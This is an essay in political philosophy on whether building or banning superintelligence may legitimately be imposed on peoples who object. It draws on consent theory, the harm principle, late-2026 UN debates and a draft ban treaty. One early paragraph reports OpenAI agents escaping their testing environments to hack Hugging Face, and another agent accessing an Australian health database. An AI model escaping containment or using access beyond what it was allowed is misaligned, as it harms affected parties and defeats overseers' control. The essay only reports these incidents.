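# Legitimacy of imposing a global decision about superintelligence on dissenting peoples

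## The two ways a decision can be forced on a people that objects

The legitimacy of a worldwide decision about superintelligence is a question in political philosophy and international law about who, if anyone, may make such a decision for peoples who reject it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters expect it to cure diseases and make the world much richer, while opponents fear that people would lose control of it or that someone would use it to do enormous harm. Most countries will probably never build a superintelligence, but what the few capable countries do about it will affect everyone.

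With most disputed technologies, countries can make different choices. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while France kept its own running, and apart from the danger of fallout, each country lives with its own decision. Superintelligence leaves much less room for that. If one country builds it and it goes badly wrong, the countries that opposed building it suffer too. A ban fails if even one capable country ignores it, so the countries that want a ban have to impose it on those that don't.

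In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. A global externality is an effect of one country's act that falls on the whole world without its agreement. AI has already produced smaller externalities that cross borders, and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts two. In July 2026 a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, though Australia had no say in how the American company ran its agents.

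Unlike a database in one country, a superintelligence that nobody could control would affect people beyond the country that built it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the risks of the most advanced models are global and that individual countries cannot contain them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that the French presidency published in November, describes both the opportunities and the risks of these models as "inherently global". If the opportunities are global too, a country that stops another from building superintelligence may also deprive third countries of benefits they wanted.

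### Peoples, states and the right to decide

A people is a group with a claim to govern itself. A state is a legal unit with a territory, a settled population, a government and the standing to deal with other states. Many peoples have their own state, but some do not, such as the Kurds, who live mainly in Türkiye, Iraq, Iran and Syria. A dissenting people is one that has rejected a decision that applies to it, or would reject it if asked. The definition needs the second condition because most peoples have never been asked about superintelligence. That condition is also its weakness, because a government or a campaigner can always claim to know how a people would answer.

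Justification and legitimacy are easily confused. Justification is the set of reasons that make a decision good, whoever makes it. Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to make a decision that others must accept.

Suppose one country, without asking anybody, sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying works, harvests improve and nobody is harmed. The decision was good, and the country may even have had excellent evidence beforehand that it would be. But it still had no right to set the temperature for everyone else, and a country that objected has a valid complaint despite the good results.

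Now suppose that all the states around a sea negotiate a treaty on fair terms and their parliaments ratify it. The treaty closes the fishery for ten years because a survey wrongly found that fish were scarce, and villages along the coast empty needlessly. The decision is bad, but the bodies that made it had every right to do so, and even a skipper who judged the stock correctly has to stay in port.

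A decision about superintelligence could have good results without being legitimate. A company might build one that cures cancer and harms nobody, even though it had no right to risk other people's lives. A legitimate decision could also have bad results, for example if a world assembly with faultless procedures banned a superintelligence that would have done immense good. Some philosophers hold that a body earns its right to rule partly by deciding well, which links legitimacy to results more closely than these examples suggest. But on that view the body must decide well reliably, so one lucky result would not be enough.

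The distinction matters because people on both sides tend to argue for the outcome they want without showing that anyone may impose it on those who object. Someone who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone has a strong reason to want a ban, but has not yet shown who may enforce it against a country that disagrees. The belief that superintelligence would end most disease is likewise a strong reason to want it built, but it doesn't establish that the builders may expose other countries to the danger.

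### What each side would impose

Building and banning both override somebody, but they do so in different ways.

| | Building over objections | Banning over objections |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Everyone, including peoples with no part in the project | Peoples who wanted the benefits, and most of all those who needed them |
| What they bear | A risk of catastrophe | The loss of a hoped-for benefit |
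| What the deciding side must do to objectors | Nothing directly; the developer works at home | Inspect them, and threaten or punish those who build |
| Whether anyone can undo it | No, if the catastrophe happens | Yes, though nobody can give back the years and lives lost in the meantime |

The contrast in the table is less sharp than it looks, because both the harm and the loss in the second row are uncertain. Nobody knows that a superintelligence would deliver the cures and the wealth, so a ban takes away a chance of them. The people who lose by a ban may never learn what they lost, or whether they lost anything.

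The last row also needs qualification. A government can repeal a ban, but repeal would come too late for a patient who dies in the eighth year of a ten-year ban, of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured in the third. A ban may also be harder to lift than intended if the body that enforces it acquires an interest in keeping it. A developer who keeps control of a superintelligence could in principle switch it off, but this would be hard in practice once copies had spread or whole economies had come to depend on it, and human extinction would be irreversible.

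Either decision can also benefit the people who objected to it. A people that opposed building superintelligence might share in the cures it produces, and a people that opposed a ban is protected from a danger it thought small. Since objectors may not end up worse off, their complaint can't only be that the decision harmed them, and is also that someone else made the choice.

A developer who builds superintelligence at home does not have to send anyone across a border or threaten anyone, and from inside that country the project looks like ordinary freedom to do research. A ban needs inspectors and some penalty to back them up, so it looks like the only coercive option. The difference may seem slight to a people exposed to the risk. The usual argument for enforcing a ban starts from their position, with John Stuart Mill's principle that power may restrain someone only to prevent harm to others.

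If states fail to agree on any rule, the countries and companies able to build superintelligence remain free to do so, and everyone else bears the risk. A failed negotiation therefore has much the same effect as a decision to permit building, except that nobody has to defend the outcome.

### A government's vote and a people's wishes

International bodies count states, which is a poor way to find out which peoples dissent. Some governments never face an election. Others win office on taxes, health care or immigration, then take a position on AI that few voters had in mind. A people without a state, or one that is a minority in another people's state, may have no vote. This is one reason self-determination (a people's right to decide its own political status and development) is part of the argument.

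At the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, the heads of two American companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked the Council for international safeguards on the technology they were building. The American government's representative told the same meeting not to create any new global structure. It would be hard to tell from that exchange what Americans wanted, because neither company speaks for the public and the government does so only loosely, as any elected government does.

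The statements and votes below, from late 2026, are those of governments. They were part of an argument over who should supervise AI, how closely and in which forum. None of them was a vote on building or banning superintelligence.

### What governments told the UN in late 2026

The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it.

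On 21 September, just before the debate opened, the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched a joint appeal. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks the UN's member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

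The Call's signatories also want stronger oversight to come "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they ask that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. A rule that slowed the leading developers might well leave poorer countries waiting longer for useful systems. The signatories at least acknowledge that somebody could lose from such a rule, but they do not explain how to prevent this.

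Reports differ on how many countries signed. The official list has 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and the president of the European Commission. The signatories therefore represent 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The accompanying announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of Finland, 2026), also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries and the Commission. Counting Finland twice would produce that total, but another country may have joined, since the Call stayed open for endorsement. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence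 race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries, which matches the number of signatures.

Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and the title of that statement also deserves some caution. The Call doesn't mention "superintelligence" or ask for a halt to anything. In the statement, Aguirre urges every country to stop work on the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself, and to shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. The Call that twenty governments endorsed is much milder. They also left open what would happen to a state that stayed outside the new institution, and the official list included neither the United States nor China.

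The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and he refused to stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the United States would monitor the technology through its own Department of Justice. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Earlier the same day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, and President Lula of Brazil had called for regulation.

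Trump also proposed renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He meant AI in general, including the systems people already use, so the new name would cause confusion if it spread. An American official who praised "super intelligence" in that sense would not be taking a position on machines that far exceed human ability.

France convened a Security Council briefing on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that such worries were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Kratsios also said America wanted its allies and partners to share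 in the benefits. That offer is aimed at countries that might fear missing out, and does not address the objection of a country that would rather nobody built superintelligence.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country has the right to choose AI technology, products and services to suit its needs, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu also described AI as the common wealth of humanity, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing it, and hoped for a global framework with broad consensus. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that, unlike Washington, China does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

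The two governments took opposing positions on whether the UN should have a role, but they were closer on whether anyone may bind a state that refuses. This is because a framework with broad consensus is one that the main objectors have accepted, and a right of each country to choose its own AI is hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban. Russia's position on this point was closer still to the American one. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that Russia's deputy representative said each state should decide on controls at the national level and international talks must rest on consensus. France went furthest in the other direction, calling for common rules, stronger safeguards and a global mechanism under the UN. Britain said it would use its leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards.

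Amodei suggested avoiding part of the disagreement by starting with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such agreements would not require overriding anyone. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time, so Washington's objection to global governance did not extend to every agreement. But countries do not seem close to unanimity about building superintelligence.

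Only one of these episodes produced a recorded vote, in late November in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI governance, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The draft affirmed that the UN has a role in convening countries on how AI can serve development, excluding military uses, and addressed support for the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which follows the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The first figure is better sourced, and the difference doesn't affect the outcome. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

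Not all of the 57 governments that voted against were hostile to global oversight. Norway, whose prime minister had launched the September Call, voted no. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

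The votes in favour were no more uniform. The Russian delegation presented them as support from countries that wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations. Cuba asked for developing countries to have a meaningful role in making AI and writing its rules. Mexico voted yes but called for respect for the existing mandates of the scientific panel and the global dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the next round of the dialogue.

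## The case that building needs the agreement of those put at risk

Governments at the UN argued mostly about who should supervise AI. A simpler objection to building superintelligence is that it would put people's lives at risk without their permission. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their agreement.
2. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a serious risk of death.
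3. Most people have not agreed to this.
4. Therefore nobody may build superintelligence until they have agreed.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) attributes to Anthony Aguirre, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares the view that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is "an impermissible imposition". Aguirre is with the Future of Life Institute, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

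The conclusion is about legitimacy, so even a developer who was right about the benefits would have to ask for agreement. Premise 2 depends on how large the danger is, and experts disagree widely about that. Premise 3 is hard to deny if agreeing means actually saying yes. Most of the philosophical dispute is therefore about premise 1 and whether anything less than actually saying yes could count as agreement.

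### The taxi driver and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5.

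Häggström points out three differences between the driver's case and Altman's. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. With AI, eight billion lives are at risk instead of four, and there is much more to gain than five minutes. And the driver asks permission, while Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives might be at risk. In Häggström's view, these differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

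Altman's position seems worse because the odds are unknown and he has not asked the people at risk. It is less clear whether the larger stakes also make it worse, because the benefits grow along with the dangers. A passenger having a heart attack might beg the driver to jump, and someone with an incurable disease could see superintelligence similarly. Even then, it is far from obvious that the driver may risk the lives of other passengers who refuse.

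The comparison has another flaw, which matters more for the argument. The driver can ask three people within seconds, and they will probably agree. Nobody can ask eight billion people, and they would give different answers if asked. A closer comparison would be an enormous bus on which some passengers want to jump and others don't.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month without any catastrophe, but a driver who lands safely on the far side has still gambled with his passengers' lives. Häggström makes a similar point about the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it couldn't have, but the people in charge did not know that at the time. The scientists who studied the question thought ignition very unlikely, and still called further work "highly desirable".

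### A right not to be put at risk

Premise 1 suggests that people have a right not to be put at risk, in addition to their right not to be harmed. Many philosophers have doubted this because everyone constantly puts others at some risk, for example by driving or lighting a gas stove. If each small risk violated somebody's right, almost nothing would be permissible.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the right not to be put at risk by denying that rights are absolute. Suppose you are away on holiday and I will die unless I take a little of a drug you own. I may take it, even though you have a right that I don't, but I then owe you compensation. McCarthy holds that overriding a right is permissible in two circumstances, leaving aside cases such as self-defence: the person consents, or the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on that person.

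McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of a hundred-unit harm counts the same as a certain harm of one unit. A Sunday drive needs very little good to justify it, while speeding needs much more, such as getting an injured person to hospital. McCarthy thinks some risks, such as exposing someone to high levels of radiation, would normally require consent no matter how much good they did.

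On this account premise 1 is too strong, because a developer would not need consent if the risk were small enough and the benefits large enough. But a small risk to each person may still be serious when everybody bears it. In one of McCarthy's examples, a man wants to dispose of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will bear a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each bear a 1 in a million risk. Each of them faces less danger than the neighbour would, but the expected number of deaths is one, compared with 0.00001 for the pond. McCarthy concludes that if using the pond is wrong then so is using the river, though he concedes that philosophers have no settled theory of how rights add up.

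McCarthy also thinks that even when it is permissible to impose a risk without consent, the person imposing it should usually still ask, unless asking would be too burdensome. Asking is harder when more people are at risk, so a developer might claim that eight billion people are too many to ask. That would excuse the developer from asking only if the benefits already justified the risk. Compensation would also be impossible after human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

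McCarthy's theory is mainly about when imposing a risk is wrong. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, asks why imposing a risk needs any justification if nobody ends up hurt. He answers that a risk can reduce a person's autonomy. A hidden trap takes away the option of stepping safely on that spot, even if the person never goes near it. A drunk driver likewise leaves people nearby with fewer safe options, whether or not they notice. Oberdiek concedes that some risks are too remote to have this effect, such as a trap in a distant forest he would never visit.

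Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's later book *Imposing Risk* for the online journal Jotwell in 2018, doubts that imposing risk is wrong because it takes away options. He imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient does will change the risk. The surgeon has wronged the patient, but hardly by making some of his choices less safe. The danger from superintelligence resembles the sponge more than the trap, because an ordinary person would be equally exposed whatever he did. McCarthy's simpler idea of a right against risk therefore supports premise 1 better than Oberdiek's account of autonomy does.

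Oberdiek offers a more useful test here, which permits a risk if nobody could reasonably reject the principle allowing it. Under this test, Amish farmers who avoid modern transport still have to put up with the danger from cars, because they take part in and benefit from other activities about as risky. This reply would not help a developer of superintelligence much, because it is hard to think of an activity that might kill everyone and is already part of the objectors' lives.

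### If everyone has a veto

Medicine's strict rule about consent gives a single non-expert, the patient or research participant, a veto, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. This works because a patient who refuses an operation mostly affects his own life, whereas someone who vetoes a railway decides for everyone who would have used it.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent does not suit engineering projects that affect large groups. If each person has a veto, such projects will stop because somebody will always refuse. But anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (Hansson, quoted in Häggström).

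Hansson also objected that planners often can't tell exactly who will be affected. This is less of a problem with superintelligence, which would affect everyone. His other objection was that a request for consent invites people to accept or refuse a finished plan, when they should have helped develop the alternatives. This applies strongly to superintelligence, because a yes-or-no vote would leave out other choices, such as a slower programme, or narrower systems that could help cure diseases without exceeding humans at nearly everything.

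Häggström accepts that the medical rule does not fit decisions on this scale, but he denies that companies may therefore go ahead. They would still need collective consent, through democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. He finds nothing of the kind at present. He also thinks the public should have a say even if superintelligence kills nobody, because it would probably disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

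Collective consent is much weaker than the individual consent that each taxi passenger could give or refuse. In an election, the majority can accept a risk on the minority's behalf, and people in other countries have no vote. Häggström wants regulation to begin in the United States, where the leading companies are, with binding international agreements soon afterwards. But even if American voters were perfectly informed, their election would give Kenyans no say over a risk that Americans had decided to take.

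*Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong, 2016) examines whether people can consent to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate system to counter climate change. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to superintelligence, since both could affect virtually everyone. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering research, researchers should notify and consult the people affected, and ideally obtain their informed consent in advance. Wong thinks getting consent from every individual is practically impossible. Future generations cannot answer. People alive today would have to judge a risk that scientists do not fully understand, and it is unclear how their consent could be voluntary if they have no way to opt out.

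Wong compares explicit consent with weaker kinds without endorsing any of them. He argues that the kind a person finds sufficient depends on how that person thinks politics should work. Supporters of participatory democracy tend to want explicit consent, while supporters of representative democracy may accept a weaker kind. This makes a worldwide decision especially difficult, because peoples disagree about how politics should work as well as about the technology.

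### Substitutes for individual consent

Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from a person's behaviour. On this view, people who accept one technology also accept any other with a similar level of risk. Wong objects that this requires an objective scale for comparing risks, and that it lets the experts who apply the scale decide for everyone else. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters has not agreed to a risk of extinction. And a people that has voted against superintelligence has explicitly refused, so others cannot infer its consent from its behaviour.

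Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were fully rational and the procedure favoured nobody. Wong notes a familiar doubt about whether an imaginary agreement can bind anyone. If the decision is acceptable because the conditions are fair, the consent adds nothing. People with different ideas of a good life may also disagree about which conditions are fair. A people that understands the facts and still refuses can argue that its actual refusal should count for more than an imaginary agreement.

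A worldwide majority vote would at least count people's actual answers. But a country of five million people has about 0.06 per cent of the world's population, so it could vote unanimously against superintelligence and hardly affect the result. Majority rule is easier to accept within a country, where the losers share institutions with the winners and can hope to win a later vote. If superintelligence caused human extinction, there would be no later vote. Giving each state one vote would help small countries, but not peoples without a state.

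Consent through governments is the most practical substitute, since governments already make treaties on behalf of their citizens. Wong discusses a 2013 proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer to accept decisions by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. But when a people's own government refuses, no other government can consent on that people's behalf. And if a people is a minority in someone else's state, the government may consent for it without its support. For example, four governments could agree to superintelligence on behalf of the Kurds in their countries without the agreement of any Kurdish institution.

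Wong also cites Kyle Whyte's proposal that some early geoengineering research should depend on a consent process that follows Indigenous peoples' own customary laws. A similar process for superintelligence would let stateless peoples speak for themselves. It would also raise Hansson's problem again, because somebody would have to decide whether one people's refusal stops the project.

### A veto over catastrophic risks only

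A defender of consent could reply to Hansson that people need a veto only over risks that are catastrophic, irreversible and inescapable. Most large projects do not meet all three conditions, so the veto would not apply to them. A dam might burst and kill thousands of people, but those who fear it can live somewhere else. Superintelligence meets all three conditions if it is as dangerous as its opponents believe, so the veto would still cover it.

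It would also need a minimum probability. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. Nobody thinks pedestrians need the world's permission. McCarthy considers a similar proposal, a right against high risks only, and objects that it's unclear where to draw the line or why there should be one. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is would also disagree about whether it had crossed the line.

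Refusing to build could be just as dangerous in some circumstances. Suppose astronomers discovered a comet heading for Earth, and only a superintelligence could work out how to deflect it in time. Building and not building would then both carry a catastrophic, irreversible and inescapable risk, and giving those at risk a veto over each would leave no permissible choice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept some risk from AI for the related reason that AI might save humanity from other dangers it faces.

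The most serious problem is that a single refusal would still be enough to prevent building. Among eight billion people, somebody will refuse anything or demand a lot in return for agreeing. Giving the veto to peoples instead of individuals would greatly reduce the number of possible refusals and fit the idea that peoples govern themselves. It would also allow the majority of each people to accept the risk for the minority. A veto for peoples is probably the most defensible version of the consent argument, but it gives each people the power to keep a possible cure from everyone else.

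### Whether nations could veto a ban

A ban would also bind peoples that had not agreed to it. Premise 1 does not give them a veto, because it covers only exposing people to a risk of death, and a ban mostly leaves people with the risks they already had. Passengers who refuse to jump the bridge do not endanger someone who is merely in a hurry. The passenger with the heart attack is a harder case, since he may die because they refuse. Whether they have wronged him depends on whether blocking a benefit can be as serious as imposing a risk.

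A broader principle would hold that no decision of this importance can bind a people without its agreement. A nation that wanted superintelligence could then veto a ban, and a nation that feared it could veto building. If both used their vetoes, nobody would have the right to build superintelligence or to stop others from building it, so in practice developers could carry on. A defender of consent who wants a ban therefore has to keep to the narrower principle and explain why a risk of death deserves a veto when the loss of a benefit does not.

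Even the narrower principle doesn't settle who may enforce it. The passengers' refusal makes it wrong for the driver to jump, but it doesn't follow that one of them may grab the wheel. McCarthy would allow proportionate force against someone who wrongly endangers others. But enforcement, for example by air strikes, may itself put people at risk of death, and those people haven't agreed either.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a detailed proposal for a ban that would not wait for every nation's agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the initial members of the executive council governing the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, and mention economic sanctions for cases where incentives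 are not enough. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up some beneficial uses of AI. A country that joined under threat of sanctions could not complain that the coalition had exposed it to a risk of extinction, but it could complain that two governments had made the decision for it, much as other countries could complain about an American company that builds superintelligence.

### Whose buy-in would count

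The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon among the supporters, so the appeal crosses the usual political lines. The Statement's website has shown 71,390 signatures, while Rost gives over 133,000, though the two counts may come from different dates.

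The Statement requires public buy-in for lifting the prohibition, but not for imposing it. This makes sense if exposing people to a risk of death needs their agreement and withholding a benefit does not. A people that wanted the benefits could still object that the ban began without its agreement.

The Statement also leaves open which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed and how to measure agreement. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the institute's polling found 64 per cent agreement with the Statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. The 5 per cent figure is for Americans, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*, and Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Their answers are good evidence that they have not agreed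 to superintelligence, but are not evidence of opinion in India or Nigeria. Even if Americans came to approve, they would not be giving permission for anyone else.

Suppose scientists eventually agreed that superintelligence was safe, and 70 per cent of the world's population wanted it, but a people of thirty million voted nine to one against it. If buy-in means a worldwide majority, the prohibition would end and the thirty million would have to live with the result. If it means that every people has to agree, their refusal would keep the prohibition in place even though billions of others wanted superintelligence.

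The condition about scientific consensus makes this conflict less severe, because the risk of death would by then be small. On McCarthy's account, large benefits could justify a small enough risk without everyone's consent. But the thirty million might refuse for other reasons. A superintelligence that worked perfectly could still end most of their jobs and change how they live, and premise 1 does not protect them from that.

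## The case for enforcing a ban on states that reject it

The demand for consent doesn't settle who may stop a developer by force, so supporters of an enforced ban need another principle. They usually borrow the harm principle, which Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) applied to society's power over individuals. Under this principle, people may argue or plead with someone for his own good, but they may force him only to prevent harm to others.

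This excludes some common reasons for wanting a ban. Someone might oppose superintelligence because it would leave people idle or dependent on machines. If a people wanted to run that risk at home, Mill would allow outsiders only to warn them. He imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth it. Häggström's taxi driver doesn't have this freedom, because he would also be endangering his passengers.

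Harm to others does not always justify interference. Mill points out that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from the other candidates' disappointment, and that society rightly does not intervene. A country whose superintelligence put foreign companies out of business would be in much the same position. The case for a ban therefore has to rest on dangers such as death or conquest rather than on losses from fair competition.

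Mill thought governments could abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them, because almost anything a person does might make some crime easier. He accepted that the state could ban the manufacture of poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But poison also has useful purposes, so he preferred to have sellers keep a register of each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. Most AI also has useful purposes, so his reasoning favours tracking powerful computers over banning AI in general. It would support a ban on superintelligence only if nobody could build it safely.

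### Prohibiting a risk

No superintelligence has harmed anyone yet, so the case for a ban needs a version of the harm principle that covers risk. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg counted preventing "the unreasonable risk of harm" to others as a relevant reason for a criminal prohibition, provided the prohibition is reasonably necessary.

Feinberg explained in *Harm to Others* (1984) how to tell whether a risk is unreasonable. The graver a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify prohibition, and vice versa. A legislator then weighs the risk against the conduct's value to the person who engages in it and to others, and it is reasonable to accept more risk from more valuable conduct.

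Human extinction is so grave that this rule could justify a ban even if extinction were very unlikely. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths. But someone who thought the danger even smaller, and expected superintelligence to end most disease, could apply the same rule and decide against a ban. The rule more strongly supports a temporary ban that leaves narrower systems alone, because it would give up fewer benefits.

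Another difficulty is that almost everyone can claim to be preventing harm. Harcourt (1999) argued in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* that the principle stops limiting coercion once every side argues from harms. Opponents of a ban can point to patients who would die waiting for a cure. If their deaths count as harm done by the ban, the principle alone can't settle the question, which then depends on how Feinberg's considerations balance.

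The philosopher Robert Nozick wanted the state to do very little, but he defended some prohibitions on risk. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why anyone should prohibit a risky act if the person doing it will pay for any damage. Part of his answer was that people would fear serious injury even if they knew they would be compensated.

Nozick also held that people who gain safety from a prohibition must compensate those it disadvantages, a condition that supporters of a ban rarely discuss. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, who might never have hurt anyone and who loses something that other people have. Nozick thought no compensation was owed to a man who is stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

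A worldwide ban on superintelligence would not put any country in the epileptic's position, because it would deny them all something that none of them has. But if a coalition allowed only its own members to have large computing clusters, outsiders would lose something that members still had. Under Nozick's condition, the coalition would seem to owe them compensation.

### From persons to states

Applying the harm principle to states requires the further assumption, among others, that an enforcer may treat a country as a single wrongdoer. When a court bans a dangerous driver from the roads, the penalty falls mostly on the driver, but sanctions fall on millions of people who had no part in their government's AI programme, including some who opposed it. A defender of the ban has to assume that these people may fairly bear part of the burden, which is easier to accept for trade restrictions than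 for air strikes.

Mill was also writing about the power of a society over its own members, and states have no common government, so the right to enforce a ban must come from somewhere else. It might belong to states collectively, acting through the UN or a very broad coalition, or each threatened state might have its own right of defence. A collective right is harder to establish, because the dissenting state may never have agreed to join the collective. An individual right of defence avoids that problem but lets each state decide when to use it.

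The principle must also protect every people, which Mill's version did not. He limited it to members of a "civilised community" and considered despotism legitimate in what he called backward states of society if it improved the people under it. Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, also wrote in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, also from 1859, that "barbarians" had no rights as a nation except to treatment that would help them become one.

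Hardly anyone would defend that exclusion today, but a similar idea can return in politer language. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers "Not if they understand the threat," which implies that a government that still refused would have failed to understand it. That may be true, but Mill also excused ruling some peoples without their agreement by claiming that they were not yet capable of judging for themselves. A ban that takes dissenting peoples seriously has to be justified by the danger they pose to others, whatever anyone thinks of their judgement.

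Mill set stricter limits on force between nations he regarded as equals. He thought it criminal to start an aggressive war for an idea, and wicked to start one out of self-interest, "except when necessary to avert from ourselves an obviously impending wrong". In *On Liberty*, he did not think any community had a right to force another to be civilised. Although he detested the polygamy of the Mormons in the American West, he opposed outside interference with them so long as they committed no aggression against other nations and let dissatisfied members leave.

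A state close to building an uncontrollable superintelligence might meet Mill's test of an obviously impending wrong, but one with a large research programme and uncertain prospects probably would not. Anyone who wants to stop that programme has to assume that so great a danger permits action earlier than Mill allowed. Feinberg's rule supports that assumption, because it requires a lower probability of harm when the harm is graver. But Feinberg was explaining when a legislature may pass a criminal law, and people accused under such a law can normally defend themselves in court.

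### What the draft treaty denies to outsiders

The most developed plan for an enforced ban is the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the book's website. The two share most rules but differ on who would be in charge.

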